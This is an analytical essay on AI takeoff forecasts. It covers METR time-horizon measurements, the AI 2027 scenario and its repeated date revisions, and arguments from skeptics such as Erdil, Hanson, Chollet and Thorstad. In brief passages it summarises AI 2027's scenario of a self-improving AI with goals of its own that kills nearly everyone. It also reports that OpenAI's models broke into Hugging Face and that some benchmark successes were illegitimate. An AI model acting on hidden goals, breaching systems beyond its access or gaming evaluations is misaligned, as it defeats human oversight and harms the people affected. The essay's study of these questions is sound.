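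Any return above about 1.8 puts the threshold below 9%. Someone who accepts Ho and Whitfill's central estimate and the staff's fourfold figure should therefore conclude that AI progress is already self-sustaining. The 6.5 could also be too high. If much of the progress in algorithms comes from improvements that work only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms on a fixed number of chips would raise the score by less. Halving the 6.5 would double the threshold.

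The 9% is at least as uncertain. If AI had made staff only twice as productive, each point would add about 4%. The calculation also treats staff productivity as the whole of research effort, although computing power matters too. If labor counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in productivity raises total effort only about 1.6 times, or 3% per point. And the staff were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8, which may not have the same score.

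These corrections all lower the estimate, but the 9% is an average over a period in which most of the gains probably came near the end. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and METR's findings suggest the same. Between the release of Claude Mythos 5 and October, the gain reported by Anthropic's staff doubled from about 6-fold to about 12-fold. A doubling meets the 15% threshold if it happens within about 4.5 points. Because these figures are again self-reports, they are a reason to keep checking rather than evidence that Anthropic has met the threshold.

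METR's estimate is consistent with the conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic has been adding chips and staff throughout, and AI can double the pace of progress under those conditions without being able to keep accelerating it once those additions stop. However, the 2026 figures make it look less likely that the old trend will continue steadily.

The companies could resolve much of this by publishing a few numbers. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, which outsiders can't estimate well because companies have disclosed little about training computation since 2024. In Tadepalli's simulations, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. The next most useful figure is how research spending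 divides among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but it hasn't said what the share is, so outsiders can't tell whether it is still negligible.

The third request is for direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the proportion of technical advances that come from AI. The best measure would be a randomized trial inside a laboratory, in which some teams get the newest model and others keep the previous one. That would measure the gain per point directly, without relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. Companies have a legitimate reason to hide the methods behind their progress, but disclosing growth rates and spending shares would help competitors much less.

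## How did AI 2027 reach its dates, and what did critics find?

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which a leading AI company automates programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence within about a year. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It is the most detailed public forecast of a fast takeoff, and JD Vance, the US vice president, mentioned it in an interview the next month. The group has since moved its dates several times, first later and then earlier. It made the latest change because METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

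Co-author Eli Lifland summarized the story in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. By early 2026, a fictional company called OpenBrain is using AI to make software progress 1.5 times as fast. A year later, its AI can do nearly all the programming, and China steals the model. The AI then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027, while evidence grows that it has goals of its own. In the ending the authors thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe, partly by luck.

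The AI 2027 team settled on the year before doing most of the modeling. Lifland told AXRP that when they started writing in 2024, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late. They made the timelines and takeoff models near the end, mainly to explain their reasoning, because changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. So a flaw in the models doesn't refute the date, but the models also give it less independent support than their detail suggests.

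### How METR measures a time horizon

The timeline model relied heavily on METR's time horizons. METR paid skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, with bonuses for speed or success, and used the average time of those who succeeded as each task's length. It gave the same tasks to AI models with no time limit. For each AI model, it fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A time horizon of one hour therefore measures task difficulty, and doesn't mean that the AI can work for only an hour.

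According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 minutes and OpenAI's o3 nearly two hours, a doubling about every seven months. Progress since 2023 has been faster. When METR revised its set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a time horizon of about 12 hours.

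METR has trouble measuring anything much longer, because the newest models fail few of its tasks. Metavert adds that when METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, it found that at least 16% were illegitimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that nobody has timed a person on many of the long tasks, so the human time is a guess. The trend is therefore least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for predicting full automation.

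### The curve that sets the date

The first milestone in AI 2027 is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. AI 2027 used two methods to date it. One extended the time-horizon trend until it reached the length the authors thought such an AI would need. The other started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for each gap between the benchmark and the real job.

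In June 2025 a writer who uses the name titotal published a long critique of these methods. The main target was a version of the time-horizon curve to which the authors had given a lot of weight, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the whole infinite series takes

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

so the curve has a vertical asymptote ten first-doublings after the start, wherever it starts. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours.

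| Time horizon at the start | Years needed if every doubling takes 5 months | Years needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 minute | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 second | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 1 microsecond | 17.8 | 4.1 |

If every doubling of task length takes the same time, starting from an AI that can do one-second tasks instead of one-hour tasks delays the superhuman coder by almost five years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the delay is 11 months, and even an AI that could do only a microsecond's work would get there in about four years. The date therefore hardly depends on what AI can do today, which is the best-measured input. It depends mostly on the length of the first doubling and on the 10% figure, which was a judgment. At 5%, an AI starting from one hour would need 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

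Titotal was right that the curve mostly determines the dates, though this doesn't make the curve wrong. Nobody thought AI had a time horizon of one second in 2025, so the lower rows are a test of the model and not a realistic case. There is also a decent argument for some upward bend. An AI that can do every task people can, however long, has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, steady doublings must break down before then. But we can't work out from this argument when the bend starts or how sharp it is. The faster doublings since 2023 could be the beginning of the bend or a one-time change of pace.

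Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, but still disagreed about method. He had already put his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes nobody had found yet. By August 2026 the group had more or less conceded titotal's main point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a forecasting method. It is unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation, if any finite one would, and people disagree so strongly about the shape of the curve that their predictions differ widely.

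### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The second half of the forecast uses a different method. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI or extra computing power, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work. The first step would take people four years (with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10), apart from a 15% chance that it takes no time. A superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress five times as fast. Later steps would take people much longer, but the speed-up grows too.

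| Step | Years for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Approximate time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 times, rising to 25 | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 times, rising to 250 | 3½ months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 times, rising to 2,000 | 2 months |

The last column assumes that the speed-up grows smoothly as the work proceeds. On these figures, AI completes 118 years of human research in about ten months, which is how the scenario fits its whole takeoff into 2027.

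The length of the takeoff is thus one guess divided by another. Nobody has a record of what AI researchers achieve in 95 years, since the field is younger than that. The speed-ups are also far larger than economists' models allow if computing power and researchers are complements. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* states this objection in its title. Under that law, a 250-fold speed-up would require AI to speed up at least 99.6% of the research, including the time spent waiting.

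AI 2027 excluded growth in computing power because its authors expected the takeoff to be over before that growth mattered much. This makes the forecast slightly conservative, but it doesn't account for delays when experiments have to wait for the chips a company already owns. Until August 2026, their takeoff model also ignored the time it takes to train a new AI with improved algorithms. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely.

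### FutureSearch's slower forecast

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates to the original forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did (FutureSearch, 2025). Its median was 2032. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes its longer timeline to research bottlenecks, commercial incentives at the leading companies, and government intervention.

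Commercial work could either slow or speed up a company's automation of its own research. Serving customers leaves fewer people and chips for that research, but the customers also pay for more chips. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now leave out government intervention, because they cover only what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this without making it clear. So the forecasters disagreed partly because they were answering different questions, and a person could accept Kokotajlo's view of the technology and still expect FutureSearch's date.

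The disagreement nearly disappeared for a while. By January 2026 Lifland had moved his forecast to early 2032, the same year as FutureSearch's. Three months later he had moved back toward his previous forecast, and FutureSearch had brought its forecast forward to 2031, mainly because so much of the news had started to resemble the scenario. FutureSearch still thought superhuman coders in March 2027 were unlikely.

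### Later, then earlier

In December 2025 the group replaced its original models with a single one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because the group assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. The forecast for superintelligence moved to 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian.

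The group also changed its milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets roughly the same test for researchers. "Top-expert-dominating AI", or top-expert AI for short, is a demanding version of human-level AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

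| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding | Lifland's median for automated coding | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 2025 | 2028 (for the intelligence explosion) | 2030 (for a superhuman coder) | Superintelligence about a year after a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Top-expert AI about 1.5 years earlier than in December |
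| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Top-expert AI by early 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | – | – | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR's new data and new models led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that second change accounts for about six months, or a third of the total shift. This kind of change worries critics because he lowered the requirement on the basis of an impression.

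In August the group added a method that doesn't use time horizons. Uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, so the time remaining was

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

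which gives May 2028. This is a big improvement on the old curve, because the answer now depends on something a company could measure. It just hasn't been measured well. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4. With an uplift of 1.2 the formula gives May 2029, and with 4 it gives September 2027.

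A third method extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue to the level that an automated coder might bring in. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method, including how much uplift or revenue to expect from an automated coder. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

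### The November 2026 forecast

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecast again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

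They tried several quick extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI leads suggest late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own productivity suggest mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Adding one more estimate, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, moved the median later again. A simple model by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, puts superintelligence about a year away if software alone can sustain the acceleration.

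The November forecast puts a lot of weight on a single estimate from Anthropic, which removed most of the evidence behind it before publication. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI then published more detailed data on itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. If OpenAI's experience is more typical, the November forecast is too early.

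In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. He finds that it completes much shorter tasks there than METR's trend or AI 2027 would suggest. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than either predicts. He argues that benchmarks favor tasks with clear-cut answers, while real work is messier. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts that start from time horizons. It matters less for METR's latest estimate of how fast the models are improving, though that estimate also covers only well-specified tasks.

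The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group has moved its forecast in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their own progress all year.

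### The scenario compared with events

AI 2027 made enough dated predictions that people could check them as the dates passed. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that nearly everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Those were the easiest predictions, and results for later ones have been more mixed, judging by reviews from FutureSearch and the AI Futures Project.

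| Prediction | Date in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates much of the coding at AI companies | Early 2026 | Happened on time |
| AI trained to write code becomes a good hacker as a side effect | Late 2025 | In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser |
| The leading company keeps its best model to itself | January 2027 | In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations |
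| The Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading company | Early 2026 | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk in February 2026; a judge blocked the label |
| China merges its AI projects and makes chips a priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers | By mid-2026 | Not achieved by August 2026 |

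AI 2027's biggest error was about public opinion. Its authors expected the public to care more about AI by now, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a member of the group relayed the argument that this shouldn't count against the dates, because public indifference doesn't slow AI progress. That seems right, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shouldn't count against them either. Overall, the scenario has been more accurate about technology than about politics.

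The group also converts its predictions into an overall pace. In April 2026 it judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August 70–90%. Before that, the blog Second Thoughts had pointed out that progress on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The group objected that this didn't mean progress as a whole was 17% as fast as expected. It had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the scenario's starting point had been too high.

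In November the same measure went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up at Anthropic is five months ahead. AI research can't have changed that much in three months, so most of the swing must come from how poorly people outside the companies could measure the speed-up, and they may still measure it poorly. This is a problem because the speed-up matters more to a fast takeoff than anything else in the table.

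### Do the moving dates count against the forecasters?

Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and he gave reasons that others could check. Forecasters who keep pushing a date back as it approaches are probably making the same mistake each time. If a forecaster uses evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, and so far Kokotajlo's record fits that.

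The models constrain the dates much less. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and data, yet their medians for automated coding were more than two years apart. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. When a reader pointed out that the two weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The dates express each forecaster's judgment about a few inputs, and the model mainly calculates what those judgments imply.

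At least one of the past year's large revisions was a mistake. The December 2025 model gave later dates largely because it assumed that AI would help less with research before full automation. If METR is right about Anthropic, that change went in the wrong direction, and the cruder April 2025 model was closer on this point. Otherwise, the November forecast is wrong.

If companies keep going at full speed, the November forecast will be easy to check, because a superhuman AI researcher will either exist by the end of 2027 or not. But they may slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the idea. A real slowdown would leave the forecast untested, much as Goertzel's condition that people really try kept his date of 2016 from being proved wrong.

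The changes in the group's forecasts matter less than they seem to for whether a singularity arrives before 2045, the date Kurzweil predicts. Every central forecast the group has published for superintelligence, from 2027 in the scenario to 2034 in its most cautious revision, is at least a decade earlier. The wide ranges around those forecasts matter more. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, gave automated coding an 80% chance of arriving by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that even this first milestone comes later.

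## Why do some forecasters doubt a fast takeoff altogether?

Some skeptics doubt a fast takeoff for general reasons that don't depend on any one model's inputs. Paul Allen and Ege Erdil doubt that human-level AI will arrive early. Robin Hanson, François Chollet and David Thorstad mainly doubt that superintelligence would follow it in a sudden burst. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that very capable AI would change the world quickly. Someone can hold one of these views without the others, and Hanson and Erdil expect explosive economic growth once machines can do most human work.

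### Does anyone have to understand intelligence first?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software would have to come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a "complexity brake" would keep all three from succeeding in time. He argued that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level becomes, and he expected AI researchers to meet the same problem.

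Kurzweil replied that month that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen implied. The human genome fits into about 50 million bytes once compressed, and he assigned roughly half of that to the brain, much of which repeats the same patterns. This is a good argument that the instructions for building a brain are short, but a weaker one that people could soon understand the result, since even a short program can behave in ways nobody can predict.

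Their disagreement about the brain didn't need to be settled, because AI companies took the third route without the understanding that Allen thought necessary. Engineers choose a type of network and a way of training it, and nobody has to know why the resulting weights work. Systems built this way have now settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for generations, so Allen's argument against early human-level AI has lost most of its force. AI Impacts had already pointed out that he gave no measure of progress that could show whether 2045 was too soon.

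The remaining, more modest claim is that some necessary abilities may be a long way off. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviews the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. But Wiblin finds the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

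### Erdil's twenty years

Those tasks are central to the most detailed case for later dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025), then at Epoch AI, where he had worked on its estimates of the returns to software research, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He thinks people overrate AI because they judge it by coding and reasoning puzzles, while real jobs are full of messy detail. He also expects AI's speed advantage to shrink as it takes on tasks that evolution made people good at. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at research tasks that require them to act on their own.

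Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue, because it reflects what customers will pay for. He estimates that remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. He finds it most plausible that the growth rate will fall by around 30% with each doubling.

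He says the exact figure doesn't matter, and any slowdown would put full automation decades away. More recent figures don't support this. A 2026 Second Thoughts comment put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Doubling again in eight months would be close to the threefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years from $60 billion to $20 trillion | Approximate date |
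|---|---|---|
| None | 5½ | 2032 |
| 10% | 8½ | 2035 |
| 20% | 14½ | 2041 |
| 30% (Erdil's path) | 29 | 2056 |
| 50% (the same dollar increase every year) | 220 | 2246 |

Only a sharp slowdown delays the date past 2045. The calculation also assumes that AI earns as much as the people it replaces. If competition made AI ten times cheaper, $2 trillion in revenue would be enough, and revenue would reach that around 2034 on Erdil's own path. Erdil could still be right, because internet revenue also looked unstoppable for a decade. But his conclusion depends heavily on the 30%, which is a guess.

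His second estimate is based on his view that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second, ten times his estimate for all human brains together. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-center chips supplied about 4 × 10²¹. If the supply kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would match all human brains in about 2031. Sustaining that growth would take many trillions of dollars a year, so Erdil has good reason to expect it to slow. However, AI could do the remote jobs without matching every brain on Earth, because only a minority of people have such jobs.

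Recent evidence counts most against Erdil's view of how progress speeds up. He didn't expect algorithmic progress to accelerate much until AI had automated a large part of the economy. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that the acceleration has already begun, though OpenAI's smaller increase makes this less certain. His more specific forecast still holds. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled, and nothing in 2026 came close to that.

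He does expect a broader singularity, in which AI automates the whole economy and the growing economy supplies more chips, data and research. He and his former colleague Tamay Besiroglu have since founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, they expected full automation in 2045 or later and were convinced it would bring explosive growth. They think the date is late because the conditions for a takeoff take decades to build up, and that earlier broad automation would bring the takeoff forward too.

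### Hanson's long view of growth

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, believes explosive growth has happened before. His article *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) divides human history into eras of steady growth separated by sudden accelerations.

| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | Population | About 250,000 years | – |
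| Farming | Farming population | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | World output | About 15 years | About 60 times |

Another acceleration of the same size would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is a little faster than his figures imply.) Hanson thought machines able to do most important mental work could cause it, because human labor is the one input that has always been scarce, and people can't be mass-produced. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. His analogy therefore gives a takeoff of about five years, which would support an early singularity if human-level AI came soon.

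Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could cause a fast takeoff on its own. In a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that intelligence is just the ability to do many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialized parts. A machine much better than people across the board would need better versions of thousands of these parts, and he argued that one team can't make that many inventions while the rest of the world stands still. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square.

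In his account, most innovation consists of small gains made by the people who build and use things. Better software would also help everybody who has access to it, so it would give no single project a lasting lead. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would have nothing to sell and would grow more slowly.

In 2008 Hanson had debated this with Yudkowsky, who expected an AI to improve itself far beyond everyone else. In posts published alongside Yudkowsky and Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Yudkowsky said that graphs of past growth were the wrong ones to extend. Throughout history, the source of invention, first natural selection and then the human brain, had stayed almost the same while its inventions accumulated. An AI that rewrote itself would change that source too. He thought drugs that raised IQ by five points might cut the economy's doubling time to about seven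 years, while an AI that rewrote its own code could cut it to far less than a month, so he saw no sense in predicting a single doubling time for both.

Hanson replied that the theory should fit the past. If changes to the inventor matter most, the largest accelerations should have followed inventions that improved thinking, such as writing and science. But writing hardly helped the first farmers, and people in many places had thought scientifically before industry took off. He guessed that industry began when the economy grew dense enough to support networks of specialists. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict population or output. Wolves that hunt better but need more food, for example, are better designed, but there may be fewer of them.

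This answer protects Yudkowsky's theory from the growth record, but it also means the record can't support the theory. Hanson has the stronger argument about history, but he assumes that the next inventor will face the same limits as the last, and history can't show whether that is true.

Their disagreement is also less about dates than it seems. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts that Yudkowsky was defending a takeoff that takes "weeks or hours" and happens in one place. A two-year takeoff involving several companies would contradict his scenario but would still be fast enough to put the singularity well before 2045. Few people still defend the sudden version. One of them reports in *Foom & Doom 1* that most safety researchers regard it as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

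### How Hanson's case looks now

In 2014 Hanson wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In 2008 he had thought copying the brain offered the best chance of getting there sooner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander points out that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying, which makes that scenario less relevant. The gap has widened since then, and a century now looks far too long for most of the abilities Hanson had in mind.

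His account of innovation has held up better. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he saw no design choice make a huge difference. The transformer, a network design from 2017, has since made one, and nearly all leading language models are based on it. But most of the progress after that has come from more computing power and many small improvements, much as he would expect.

The companies have escaped his dilemma about secrecy. They sell the use of their models over the internet but keep their methods secret, so they get revenue without giving away the discovery. They also aren't small projects with a tiny share of the world's resources, since investment in AI is approaching a trillion dollars a year. A company that got a large lead could afford to extend it.

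In a 2022 statement quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, Hanson still argued that a sudden takeoff would require far lumpier progress than the history of innovation suggests. He added that AI systems were close to one another in ability, were improving gradually, and didn't seem "remotely inclined to mount a coup". The leading companies' systems are still roughly close in ability. Whether they are improving gradually depends on what counts as gradual. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the best measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between two versions of Claude released two and a half months apart, although the writer doesn't take the exact figure literally. Hanson's last observation has held up least well, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was far from a coup but was the kind of behavior whose absence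 had reassured him.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain placed in an octopus at the bottom of the sea, for example, would probably not survive long. He argued that most of what people can do comes from the civilization around them, so an AI couldn't become vastly more intelligent just by improving its own "brain".

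*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes a related objection from Jeff Hawkins, an inventor who also studies the brain. He said intelligence comes largely from experience, so a machine would need time to train in each field, however good its design. The page replies that a machine with copies all over the internet could learn from billions of experiences at once and pass the lessons to every copy. Present systems can't fully do this because companies usually freeze a model's weights after training. But companies do collect what models learn from practice and train the next version on it.

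Chollet is right that people owe most of their abilities to civilization, but language models learn much of the same knowledge from human writing. His point is stronger for medicine or manufacturing than for AI research. The environment for an AI that studies AI is code and computers, where copies can run many experiments at once. So dependence on the environment is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but a much weaker reason to expect that self-improvement won't start.

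He later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and created the ARC puzzles to test it. Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning, which suggests that AI is no longer confined to the situations it trained on. But the test's games are far simpler than a laboratory or a business.

### Linear on which scale?

Chollet's other argument is that science already improves itself. Scientists build better instruments and computers, which help them do more science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet he estimates that scientific progress has been roughly linear. Thorstad (2024) makes a similar argument about AI in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He cites a study in which performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modeling of underground oil improved only linearly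 while computing power grew exponentially.

These results depend on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. If a program gains the same number of rating points each year, its rating rises linearly while its odds of winning rise exponentially. The scale also matters for computer chips. As the number of researchers grew exponentially, chips improved linearly if progress is counted in doublings, but exponentially if it is counted in components.

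Both ways of counting are valid, but neither settles how quickly a takeoff would go. Linear progress would be enough for a takeoff if each equal step multiplied AI's contribution to research by the same factor and the next step didn't become harder just as quickly. Economists try to measure whether this holds by estimating the return to research, which can't be read from a graph of chess ratings.

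Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that rises exponentially, and said nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon's doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months. At that rate, the horizon would grow a thousandfold in under three years.

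Thorstad could fairly reply that this growth took an enormous increase in inputs. By Aschenbrenner's figures, computation and algorithms together grow about ninefold or tenfold a year, while at METR's doubling time of 131 days the time horizon grows about sevenfold. Performance on this measure still rises a little more slowly than the inputs. But it rises exponentially, which Thorstad claimed it wouldn't. Later evidence has weakened his argument from past performance more than his other arguments.

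### How much evidence does a singularity need?

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence. He denies that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He considers the claim that it would do so extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence and needs correspondingly strong support. He also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, physical limits constrain progress, and performance grows more slowly than computing power.

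Thorstad's best illustration is a 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, made by extending its accelerating growth. The curve had fitted the past well, but there are now about eight billion people, and Thorstad cites a projection that the number will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A good fit to past growth can't show how long that growth will last, or that it will end soon. When it ends depends on how much room is left to grow. Davidson and colleagues guess that AI software could improve by about 12 more orders of magnitude, and even if the true figure is half that, a thousandfold improvement would still be possible.

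The first premise is harder to assess. Infinite growth would be extraordinary, but Thorstad also treats sustained exponential growth as a very strong assumption, and computer hardware has kept that up for decades. Hanson's eras show that very large accelerations have happened at least twice. An early singularity also doesn't require growth to accelerate throughout. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, and he is right that this isn't explosive. If it doubled every four months, the same rise would take just over three years without any acceleration.

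Thorstad is persuasive in his criticism of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which Chalmers supports by contrasting Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing was but designed no computers.

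His criticism of Bostrom is less successful. Bostrom models the growth of a machine's intelligence, I, as

rate of growth = optimization power / recalcitrance

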